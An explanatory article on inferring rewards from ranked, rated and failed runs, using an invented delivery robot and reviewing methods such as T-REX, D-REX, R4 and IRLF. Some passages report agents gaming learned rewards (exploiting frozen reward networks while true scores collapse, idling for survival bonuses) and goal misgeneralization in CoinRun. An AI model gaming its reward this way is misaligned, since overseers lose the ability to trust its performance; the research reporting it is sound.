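# Inferring an agent's reward from ranked and failed runs

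## Runs, rewards and the assumption that behaviour is competent

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that estimates what an agent's behaviour is aimed at. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which scores what a system does, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, credit the idea to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control and to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. They distinguish IRL from behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions directly without estimating an objective.

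IRL is appealing because many tasks are easier to show than to score. A good driver balances speed against safety and comfort, but few drivers could write down how much weight to give each. For most of its history IRL therefore relied on recordings of people who were good at the task. Some researchers have since used worse runs, which someone has ranked, rated or marked as failures. Such runs are often plentiful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) points out that people learn to drive by trial and error, and that saying whether an attempt failed is much easier than writing a reward function for driving. Earlier methods had treated failed attempts as noise and filtered them out.

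### A delivery robot

An invented robot carries parcels along a hallway that contains a vase. A *state* describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including where the robot is, whether it holds the parcel, and whether the vase is intact. The robot takes an *action*, such as a step forward, and a new state follows with some probability. The robot's *policy* gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state. A *run* (many papers say "trajectory") is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. A *reward function* gives each state, or each pair of state and action, a number for how good it is, and the *return* of a run is the sum of those numbers. Some authors discount later rewards by a fixed factor per step, but the robot's runs are short enough to use plain sums. A policy is *optimal* for a reward function if no other policy has a higher expected return.

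A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. In IRL, the investigator has all of these except the reward.

Many methods narrow the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features. The return of a run is then w · f, where f lists the run's total of each feature and w lists the weights. Each of the robot's runs has three features: whether it delivered the parcel (1 or 0), how many steps it took (in tens), and whether it broke the vase (1 or 0). A judge, say the building manager, values these with weights (3, −1, −1).

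| Run | Parcel delivered | Steps (tens) | Vase broken | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 3 − 1.0 = 2.0 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 − 0.6 − 1 = 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.4 − 1 = −1.4 |

The judge ranks the runs A, B, C, D. Run A is the shortest delivery that leaves the vase intact. Run B is four steps shorter but breaks the vase. Runs C and D never deliver, and the judge would call both failed runs. The investigator sees the runs, and perhaps the ranking, but has to infer the weights.

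### Why the classic methods need a competent agent

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined the problem as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". Without an assumption about how an agent's reward is linked to its movements, a record of those movements can rule out very little about the reward. Optimality is the simplest such assumption, and it turns each choice into an inequality. Suppose a perfectly competent robot could produce either A or B and always produces A. Then A's return must be at least B's, which works out to 0.4w₂ − w₃ ≥ 0, where w₂ is the weight on steps and w₃ the weight on the vase. If ten steps carry a penalty of 1, a broken vase must carry a penalty of at least 0.4, which is the penalty for the four extra steps in A.

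Setting every weight to zero satisfies these inequalities. Every run then has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal, including one that always produces run D. The all-zero reward is the simplest of many rewards that fit, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy and addressed with the heuristic of preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Observing more behaviour of the same kind does not solve the problem, because the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note. Forbidding the all-zero reward does not help much either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires the rewards to add up to one, but this still allows a constant reward, equal in every state and for every action, which also fails to distinguish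 good behaviour from bad.

A single pair of unequally ranked runs is enough to rule out the all-zero reward. If the judge ranks A above C, a reward that gives both runs 0 does not fit the ranking. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) make this argument for ranked data in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*.

One early response to degeneracy was to stop trying to identify the true reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng looked for a policy whose *feature expectations*, the average totals of each feature, come close to the expert's. Because the return is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same averages earn the same expected return whatever the weights are. The learner can thus perform about as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, without recovering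 that reward. It will also perform about as badly, so if the demonstrating robot drops half its parcels, a policy that matches its averages will too.

Nobody drives or delivers perfectly, and later methods allowed for that with noise. The best known is maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Many distributions over runs have the same feature averages as the recorded behaviour. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference between runs beyond what the averages require. Where actions have certain outcomes, it takes this form:

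P(run) = exp(w · f) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Runs with equal returns are equally likely, and the probability of a run grows exponentially with its return. The algorithm fits the weights by adjusting them until the feature averages they predict match the recorded ones.

If A, B, C and D were the only runs available to the robot, the judge's weights would give them probabilities of about 61, 34, 3 and 2 per cent. The model therefore allows for failures but treats them as rare, and rarer the more reward they lose.

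The assumption that behaviour is competent is a fair description of some agents. Ziebart and colleagues tested a model that makes this assumption on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back for testing, the model's predicted route shared about 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 72 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. But taxi drivers know their city, and the researchers had also discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, which may have removed trips where the driver was lost and circling.

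### What happens when the agent tries and fails

Now suppose the robot has a weak gripper. It was built to deliver parcels and heads for the right door, but it drops the parcel in most runs. In twenty runs, it produces A and B twice each and C and D eight times each. An investigator who does not know about the gripper fits the maximum-entropy model to these runs, again assuming that A, B, C and D are the only possible runs, and gets weights of (−1.39, 0, 0). The investigator concludes that the robot dislikes delivering parcels and is indifferent to everything else.

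The arithmetic is short. A and C differ only in whether the parcel arrives. C is four times as common as A, and the model can explain this in one way only, by a delivery weight of ln(1/4), which is −1.39. Turning up the noise does not help. Noise of this kind can bring the better and the worse of two runs closer to equally likely, but it never makes the worse one more common. (Had the robot produced all four runs equally often, the fitted weights would have been exactly zero, and the degenerate reward would have come back as the best estimate.)

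The mistake would disappear if the investigator knew how often the gripper slips and included that in the transition probabilities, since the model would no longer treat a delivery as something the robot could have chosen. The error comes from limits on the agent's ability that the investigator has left out of the model. Kim and colleagues note that fitting by likelihood gives high reward to whatever the agent does often, even where that does not reflect optimal behaviour. Brown and colleagues grant that maximum-entropy methods tolerate occasional lapses, but argue that they still fit a reward that justifies the recorded behaviour, so the result depends on how well the agent performed.

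Bad luck with a gripper is a simple case because the fault lies in the body, but an agent can also fail through poor planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studied a maze in which each key can open only one door. In one run, the agent is trying to reach a blue gem, uses its first key on the first door in its way, and gets stuck because it did not realize it needed the two keys at the bottom of the maze. The team modelled the agent as a planner that searches only a limited distance ahead before acting, and this model still identified the blue gem as the likely goal. They also asked people to guess the goal in ten such runs, six of them inefficient or failed. The planner model's guesses correlated with the average human guess at 0.89, against 0.51 for a standard model with noise in each action. Only eight people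 took part, and agreement with people does not show that the guesses were right. The gap arises because, when the agent turns back to fetch a forgotten key, the noisy-action model can treat the retreat as random steps and keep its first guess.

An agent that is still learning raises a different difficulty, because its mistakes change over time. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers. They consider what an observer can infer when the only assumption is that the learner's average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. The observer can identify the best action, and copying the learner's latest action comes close to doing so. But the observer cannot in general recover the reward itself, because for any method of inference there is some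 such learner on which the total error grows in proportion to time. The observer can learn more about the reward if the learner's choices follow the exponential noise rule around an improving estimate of it, because how often the learner picks each inferior action then indicates how inferior that action is.

### Agent, judge and investigator

In the classic setting, one expert supplies both the behaviour and the standard for judging it, and the reward to be inferred is the expert's own. Ranked data separate these roles. The *agent* produces the runs, the *judge* ranks, rates or labels them, and the *investigator* infers a reward from the result. Papers do not always distinguish these roles. Brown and colleagues describe a demonstrator with an internal goal who ranks their own attempts. In their simulated walking tasks, however, the runs came from a program saved at intervals during its training,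 and the simulator's true score determined their ranking. Conflating agent and judge did no harm there, because the program was being trained on that same score.

Inferring an agent's reward from a ranking goes wrong when the agent and the judge have different standards. Suppose a second judge, a dispatcher who wants parcels delivered quickly and does not care about the vase, ranks the robot's four runs with weights (3, −1, 0). The returns for runs A to D become 2.0, 2.4, −1.0 and −0.4, and the ranking becomes B, A, D, C. An investigator would infer a different reward from this ranking, although the robot has not changed, because a ranking is evidence of the judge's reward.

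Ranked data are especially useful when the agent is bad at the task. The judge ranks run C below run B whether the robot in C dropped the parcel or never meant to deliver it, so the investigator can learn from the failure without explaining it. But the investigator must now assume that the judge is competent, which means seeing what matters in each run and comparing runs systematically. The most common model of these comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the probability of preferring one run to another a logistic function of the difference in their returns, so it again treats choice as noisy.

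### Failing at a goal and having another one

The reason for a failure matters if the investigator wants to know the robot's objective rather than the manager's. In run C, the robot took ten steps, did not deliver the parcel and left the vase intact. It could have been trying to deliver the parcel and lost its grip, or its objective could have been to reach the end of the hallway with or without the parcel. The record would contain the same three numbers in either case, and the judge would call the run a failure.

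Researchers who study trained systems have names for the two cases. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They counted a run in which the agent died or got stuck as a failure of capability, and a run in which it missed the coin and reached the end as *goal misgeneralization*, though both score low. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), apply the term when a system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits some other goal.

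The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate model of what is rewarding. Improving the world model should make the system less clumsy. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement can make things worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

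Some failures are hard to classify. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who hold false beliefs, or whose choices are inconsistent over time because they give too much weight to the near future. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) adds mistakes in which an agent confuses its goal with a similar one. A robot that faultlessly carries a parcel to flat 12 when the label reads 21 has pursued the wrong target, yet it seems odd to say it wants to serve flat 12.

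Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. A low-scoring system counts as having misgeneralized its goal if its runs are more probable under the hypothesis that it is pursuing some reward than under the hypothesis that it is an unoptimized mechanism. Calculating the first probability requires a model of how an agent pursues a reward, and the popular choice they name is the maximum-entropy model. The test for whether a failure was competent therefore relies on the same assumption that led to the misreading of the robot with the weak gripper.

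Their coin experiment is better supported than the formula because the researchers could intervene. They knew what the training had rewarded, had watched the agent reach the coin, and could move the coin. Even so, more than one objective fitted the agent's behaviour (it might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level), and they ran further experiments before settling on "move right". The equivalent test for run C is to give the robot a parcel that it cannot drop and send it down the hallway again. If it was built to deliver and only its grip was at fault, the parcel should now arrive. If its objective was the end of the hallway, it will roll past the correct door still holding the parcel.

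## Learning a reward from ranked runs

The judge's ranking of the robot's four runs constrains the weights only if some rule links returns to rankings. Most of the methods in this section use the Bradley-Terry model, which takes this form:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the returns of the two runs. The probability depends only on the difference between them, just as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Under the building manager's weights, A's return is 0.6 higher than B's and 3.4 higher than D's, so the manager would rank A above B about 65 per cent of the time and above D about 97 per cent of the time.

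The investigator applies this rule in reverse, looking for the reward that makes the judge's actual comparisons most probable. In practice, this means minimising the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability of each comparison:

Loss = −Σ ln P(better run preferred to worse run)

A comparison adds a lot to the loss if its outcome is very unlikely under the current reward, and almost nothing if its outcome is nearly certain.

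This is much easier to compute than maximum-entropy IRL, whose constant Z is a sum over every run the robot could have produced. The Bradley-Terry loss involves only the runs that the judge compared, so the investigator does not need to know how the environment works. Brown and colleagues point out that the problem becomes binary classification.

### One step of fitting

Suppose the investigator uses all six pairs from the ranking A, B, C, D and starts with every weight at zero. Every run then has a return of 0, so the model gives either order of each pair a probability of 0.5. To reduce the loss, each pair's update moves the weights in the direction of the better run's features minus the worse run's. The update is weighted by the probability the model currently gives to the wrong order, which is 0.5 for all six pairs.

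| Better run, worse run | Parcel delivered | Steps (tens) | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, D | 1 | 0.6 | −1 |
| B, C | 1 | −0.4 | 1 |
| B, D | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C, D | 0 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Sum | 4 | 1.4 | −2 |
| Half the sum | 2 | 0.7 | −1 |

With a step size of 1, the new weights are (2, 0.7, −1). The four runs now have returns of 2.7, 1.42, 0.7 and −0.72, which put them in the judge's order. The weights on delivery and on the vase have the right signs after one update. But the weight on steps is +0.7 when it should be −1, so the learned reward is higher when the robot takes longer.

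The sign is wrong because of the particular runs in the set. The manager dislikes extra steps but cares more about the parcel and the vase, and the two runs that broke the vase were also the two shortest. The better run is the longer one in four of the six pairs, and the shorter one only in the pair of B and C.

More training on the same pairs does not correct the sign. The weights keep growing, because larger weights make the same correct predictions with more confidence, but their proportions settle at about 2 to 0.34 to −0.86. The loss does not reveal the mistake either. It falls from 4.16 to 1.13 after the first step, slightly below the loss of 1.18 for the manager's true weights.

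The mistake starts to matter when a robot is trained on the learned reward. A robot that wandered the hallway for 50 steps without delivering anything or touching the vase would get a return of 3.5 under the learned weights, more than run A's 2.7. The manager would give the same run −5. Many other sets of weights also reproduce the ranking, so these four runs are not enough to determine which set is right. A fifth run that delivered the parcel in 20 steps and left the vase intact would help, because it would differ from A only in length and the manager would rank it lower.

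### From hand-made features to neural networks

Researchers were learning from comparisons well before they used neural networks. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, divides the earlier work into three groups, which used comparisons to learn a policy directly, a model of the preferences, or a reward function. Learning a reward function this way is called preference-based IRL. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami applied it to dialogue systems in 2012, and Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann published a version in 2016 that didn't need a model of the environment. Brown and colleagues note that these methods only considered rewards that were weighted sums of hand-made features, like the delivery robot's three.

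*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-made features with a neural network that estimates the reward. Three processes run in parallel. The agent acts and trains on the network's current estimate. People watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and choose the better clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them. The network trains on all the comparisons collected so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

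"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" modifies the Bradley-Terry model by assuming a 10 per cent chance that any answer is random. In the plain model, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap in returns grows, but people occasionally misjudge even obvious pairs. The paper also shifts the learned rewards to an average of zero before training the agent, because comparisons don't determine their overall level.

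Christiano and colleagues credit Akrour and others with the same basic approach, though earlier researchers had mostly worked on small problems. Akrour's team asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano's team used short clips instead, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward function by hand.

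In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added recordings of an expert playing the games. They first trained the agent to imitate the expert, then used up to 6,800 comparisons to improve on the imitation. In some experiments they also generated comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and labelling the expert's as better. This helped in three games where an agent rarely finds points by exploring. It hurt in Breakout, where the recorded play was poor, because the automatic labels brought back the assumption that the demonstrator is competent.

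In most of these experiments the judge was a program that could read the true score. When people judged instead, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, this was partly because the human judge marked down clips in which the character died, while the game doesn't deduct points for dying.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested reward networks without further judging. They froze the networks from successful experiments and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited flaws in the frozen networks, and their predicted reward climbed while their true score collapsed. A judge who keeps comparing clips during training can mark such behaviour down once it appears.

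### T-REX

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues published in 2019, lacks that protection because the judge only ranks a fixed set of runs at the start. But it needs very little judging. Its Atari experiments used 12 ranked runs per game, which give only 66 pairs, whereas Ibarz and colleagues used thousands of comparisons.

Sixty-six pairs are too few to train a network on raw screen images, so T-REX makes more pairs from segments of the runs. It picks two runs, cuts a segment of the same length from each, and labels the segment from the higher-ranked run as the better one. For most games, it used 6,000 such pairs, with segments 50 to 100 observations long. The segment from the better run had to start at least as late in the game as the other, so that no pair matched the opening of a good run with the end of a bad one.

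A segment thus inherits the rank of its run, regardless of what happens in it. Because run B ranks above run C, a segment of B in which the robot smashes the vase would count as better than a segment of C in which it rolls quietly along. Brown and colleagues accept that many labels will be wrong in this way and rely on the large number of pairs to compensate.

The network takes four consecutive frames and outputs a reward for that state. The researchers blacked out the score and the number of lives, which would have revealed the answer. A segment's return is the sum of its predicted rewards, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the returns of two segments. Once the network has learned to predict the labels, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a new agent on the network's output for 50 million frames, without access to the true score.

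The "extrapolation" in the name refers to the hope that the learned reward will also be accurate for runs better than any in the ranked set. If it is, the new agent can outperform the demonstrator. In the main Atari experiments, the demonstrations came from partly trained agents, which played badly, and were ranked by their true scores. A second experiment used human labels to rank the same runs. The table gives the game scores from both experiments, and each score is the best average from three training runs.

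| Game | Best ranked run | T-REX, true ranking | Human labels that were correct | T-REX, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 63.0% | 3,457.2 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 88.1% | 253.2 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 79.6% | −13.0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 80.4% | 655.3 |
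| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 84.7% | 1,005.3 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. This was striking in 2019, when imitation methods usually did no better than the demonstrator's average. A high score does not guarantee an accurate reward, so the researchers also compared predicted returns with true scores on runs the network had not seen. The two agreed well in five games and less well in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero.

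In Q\*bert, which had the largest improvement in the table, the agent had found a repeatable way to score points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. None of the demonstrations contained this trick, so the improvement is not evidence of an accurate reward. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, the agent scored nothing. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long, close games, which is the delivery robot's mistake on a larger scale.

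Brown and colleagues attribute the Pong result to overfitting to poor demonstrations. Two details of the method may have contributed. The segments in each pair are equally long, so adding the same amount to the reward of every state leaves every comparison unchanged. The rankings therefore don't determine whether the reward for an extra step is positive or negative. Before training the agent, the researchers also passed the network's output through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so every extra step earned the agent a positive reward.

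T-REX's gains on simulated robots were limited. When the ranked runs showed a two-legged running robot that had only learned to crawl, T-REX produced a faster crawl. The robot covered 46.9 units of distance, compared with 12.5 in the best demonstration and 199 for an agent trained on the true reward. On a four-legged robot called Ant, T-REX had better demonstrations to learn from but covered only 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 in the best demonstration.

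The researchers also measured how many ranking errors the method tolerates. They swapped neighbouring runs in the list for Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, and found that performance held up until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. The human labels often contained more errors than that. For each pair of videos, six workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose the better player, and the majority choice became the label. The paper's main text gives the accuracy of these labels as 63 to 88 per cent, although its appendix gives 58.6 per cent for Enduro.

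T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games with these labels. Label accuracy was a poor predictor of which five, since T-REX did well on Beam Rider with 63 per cent accuracy but failed on Pong with almost 80 per cent. The 15 per cent tolerance is a finding about Hopper and can't be assumed to hold in general.

### Rankings without a judge

Even 66 comparisons take effort, and recorded behaviour often comes with no ranking. Brown and colleagues tried ranking the simulated robots' runs by the order in which a learning agent had produced them, assuming that later runs are better. The results were mostly close to those from the true ranking. They were slightly better on the crawling robot, at 51.4 units against 46.9 with the true ranking, but worse on Ant with the better demonstrations, at 1.3 against 7.3.

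The assumption was safe here because the agent was learning from the true reward. In other settings, the order of learning reflects whatever the agent was getting better at. Suppose the delivery robot had trained on the dispatcher's reward, which puts speed above the vase. Its later runs would break the vase more often, and an investigator who ranked the runs by date would learn a reward that favors broken vases. That result would mislead someone who wants the manager's reward, though it could be useful for finding out what the training encouraged.

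*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduces D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which creates a ranking by adding noise. D-REX trains a policy to copy a few unranked runs, then uses that policy to produce new runs at several noise levels. At higher levels, the policy more often takes a random action instead of the one it has learned. D-REX ranks less noisy runs higher and passes the ranked runs to T-REX. Features that become more common with noise get a negative weight, and those that become rarer get a positive one.

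This works if the copied policy is better than random and gets steadily worse as noise increases. The researchers checked this assumption on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, and average performance did fall almost steadily. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it averaged −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

Run length caused trouble again, because the learned reward often gave the agent a small amount just for staying alive. Some agents stayed at the start screen and collected it. The researchers added four runs in which the player does nothing and ranked them last themselves. They acknowledge that this builds some knowledge of the games into the reward.

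To test how much of D-REX's success came from a bonus for survival, they also trained an agent whose only reward was 1 for every time step. D-REX scored higher in six of the seven games. In Enduro and Seaquest the survival agent scored almost nothing, because a player can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing. But the survival agent beat the best demonstration in three games, including Q\*bert, where it scored 17,074 against 850. Beating the demonstrator is thus weak evidence that a method has inferred the demonstrator's goal, at least in games where surviving tends to bring points.

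Ranking runs by noise also has a bias that these experiments could not reveal, because their demonstrators had all trained on the true score. If a delivery robot reliably takes a short cut through a vase, random actions would make it miss the vase more often. Broken vases would then be most common in the least noisy runs, and D-REX would give them a positive weight. So D-REX still relies on a weaker version of the assumption that the agent is competent.

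In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) infer a reward from data on which demonstrator took each action. They assume that several demonstrators mix the same good and bad behaviour in different, unknown proportions. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator took an action, and the method uses these predictions to estimate each demonstrator's skill and the probability that a given action is good. They base the reward on that probability. The method could swap "good" and "bad" throughout and explain the data equally well, so an expert has to label at least one example to settle which is which.

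### Ratings in place of pairs

A judge can also rate runs one at a time. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) ask the judge to put each run into a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". This uses the judge's time efficiently, because 100 ratings split evenly among four classes give an order for 3,750 pairs of runs, whereas 100 comparisons give an order for 100 pairs.

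Their method, Ranked Return Regression or R4, draws one run from each class and uses the current reward to calculate its return. It then ranks the returns from 0 upwards and compares each run's rank with its class number. The loss is the average squared difference:

Loss = (1/n) Σ (rank of run i − class of run i)²

Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so they provide no gradient. R4 uses "soft" ranks, which vary smoothly with the returns. For example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2, but their soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

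Suppose the manager rates run A 3, B 2, C 1 and D 0. A reward with weights (0.5, 0, −1) puts C above B. With ordinary ranks, both runs are one place off, so the loss is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The manager's own weights have a loss of zero, but so do the weights (2, 0.7, −1), even though they have the wrong sign on steps.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that, in this case, a reward minimises the loss if and only if it puts the classes in the right order. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, the network can represent the judge's reward, and the ranks are exact. The judge's reward always meets this condition, but the theorem does not show that it is the only reward that does.

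This still improves on an earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning, which White and colleagues published in 2024. That method divides the range of returns into a fixed band for each class and pulls every run's return towards the middle of its band. If the manager rated both C and D "bad", the method would pull their returns together, although the manager's reward gives them −1.0 and −1.4. The judge's true reward may therefore not minimise the older method's loss. R4 lets runs in the same class have different returns.

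According to Kharyal and colleagues, one advantage of ratings is that a judge can call two runs equally bad, whereas a comparison can only mark them as equal. But R4's loss does not use this information, because it depends only on the order of the classes.

In the first experiments, a program rated runs of three simulated robots according to their true returns. The researchers trained agents on the rewards that R4 and the older rating method had learned from the same data. On each of the three tasks, R4's agents either learned faster or finished with higher returns. The paper reports p < 0.03 throughout, but for the task in which an arm reaches for a target, its appendix gives p-values of 0.040 for the final return and 0.053 for the speed of learning.

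The second set of experiments collected ratings while the agent was learning, on six simulated tasks. It tested R4 against the older rating method again and added three methods that learn from pairwise comparisons, called PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. R4 finished with significantly higher returns than all four on four of the tasks. The widest gap was on making a humanoid figure stand up, where R4 reached 537 and the next best method reached 30. On the two tasks with a four-legged robot, R4 and the older rating method performed about equally well. The paper also claims that R4 learned significantly faster than every other method on three tasks, but the results in its appendix meet its own threshold of p < 0.0125 only for the humanoid.

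The researchers also measured how closely each learned reward agreed with the true one about the order of runs, on a scale from −1 to 1. R4's reward agreed best on two of the three tasks they checked. On the third, a running robot, PEBBLE's reward scored 0.88 against 0.60 for R4's, but R4's agent earned far more true reward, at 748 against 464. As with T-REX in Q\*bert, the agent's performance was a poor guide to the accuracy of the reward it had trained on.

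R4 can tolerate many mistaken ratings because its loss is a squared difference, which makes the best rank for a run the average of the ratings it would receive. The order is therefore right as long as better runs get higher ratings on average, even if many single ratings are wrong. When the researchers shifted some of the ratings by one class on a balancing task, R4 with 80 per cent of its ratings shifted did about as well as the older method with 10 per cent shifted. A judge who consistently overrates a certain kind of bad run would do more damage, since those errors would not average out.

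Eight people then rated clips of two simulated robots, each using as many classes as they liked, from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. R4's agents still did better than those of the older rating method on both robots, with average returns of 1,410 against 724 on Hopper. The participants had read instructions on which behaviour was good or bad, so their standards were partly shared. The study did not include any method based on pairwise comparisons, so it does not show whether the same people would have taught the robots more by comparing clips than by rating them.

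## Using failed runs as negative evidence

Ranking and rating methods put a failed run at the bottom of a scale. An investigator can also treat it as an example of behaviour that a good policy should not resemble, which changes how the run affects the reward estimate.

The delivery robot shows why failures are useful. Suppose the investigator has only the two successes, A and B, and knows that the manager prefers A. The difference between their features is (0, 0.4, −1). The first entry, for delivery, is zero because both runs delivered the parcel, so the manager would prefer A whether the weight on delivery was 3, 0 or −100. More successes would not help, because they would all deliver the parcel too. Classic IRL avoids this problem by assuming that the robot could have failed and chose not to, but ranked data were meant to replace that assumption.

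Comparisons with the failed runs put a lower limit on the delivery weight. A and C differ only in whether the parcel arrived, so ranking A above C means the weight is positive. Ranking B above C means the weight is greater than the penalty for a broken vase minus the penalty for the four extra steps in C. With the manager's weights on steps and the vase, the delivery weight must be above 0.6. It has no upper limit, since raising it further leaves the order of the four runs unchanged.

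Researchers use failed runs in three main ways. One is to treat the failed run as the worse one in a comparison and use the same Bradley-Terry loss as before. This keeps the most detail, because the manager can also say which of two failures was worse.

Another way to use failed runs is to train a classifier to separate them from successes and use its output as the reward. This needs only one label per run, but it loses the order within each group. If a logistic classifier starts with zero weights, its first update on the robot's runs is in the direction (1, 0.1, 0), the average features of A and B minus those of C and D. The vase feature gets no weight in this update because one success and one failure broke the vase. The manager's dislike of broken vases shows only in the rankings of A above B and C above D, which the labels don't record.

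The third way uses only the failures' feature expectations, and looks for a reward whose policy has different ones. (*Learning from Failures* (2025) uses "failures" in another sense, for cases that an inferred reward gets wrong.)

### Inverse reinforcement learning from failure

Shiarlis and colleagues took the third approach in inverse reinforcement learning from failure, or IRLF, which they believed was the first IRL algorithm to learn from successes and failures together. It extends maximum causal entropy IRL, a version of the maximum-entropy method for environments where actions have uncertain outcomes. The original method solves this problem:

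maximise H(π) subject to μₖ(π) = μₖ(S) for every feature k

H(π) is the causal entropy of the policy π, which measures how random its actions are given everything that has happened so far. μₖ(π) is the policy's average total of feature k, and μₖ(S) is the average in the successful runs. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, a number that measures how hard the constraint pulls on the solution, and these multipliers serve as the reward weights. The algorithm computes the policy for its current weights u, compares the averages, and corrects the weights with a step size α:

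u ← u − α(μ(π) − μ(S))

If the policy delivers less often than the successes did, the weight on delivery goes up.

The obvious way to add failures is to require a gap between the policy's averages and theirs:

|μₖ(π) − μₖ(F)| > gₖ

The algorithm would then make each gap gₖ as large as possible. This is hard because the absolute value makes the constraint nonlinear. A policy can satisfy it by having either enough more or enough less of a feature than the failures, but not an amount in between. Shiarlis and colleagues judged that attempts to make the constraint linear soon became unwieldy. They also considered adding a weighted sum of the differences to the objective, but that would have required searching for the policy and the new weights at the same time, and recomputing the policy's averages after every change.

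Their solution gives each difference a name, zₖ = μₖ(π) − μₖ(F), and treats this as an equality constraint. The objective becomes:

H(π) + Σ θₖzₖ − (λ/2) Σ θₖ²

The algorithm chooses the new weights θₖ freely, and the penalty λ stops them from growing without limit. For any given zₖ, the best choice is θₖ = zₖ/λ. Substituting this into the objective leaves a bonus of zₖ²/2λ for each feature, so IRLF in effect rewards the squared distance between the policy's averages and the failures' averages. The multipliers on the new constraints, v, equal θ, which gives them a simple formula:

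v = (μ(π) − μ(F)) / λ

The algorithm then computes a new policy for the reward with weights u + v and repeats both updates.

The failure weights push the policy further in whichever direction it already differs from the failed runs. v rewards delivery if the policy delivers more often than the failed runs did, and penalises it if the policy delivers less often. Failures do not show which direction is better, so that information has to come from the successes.

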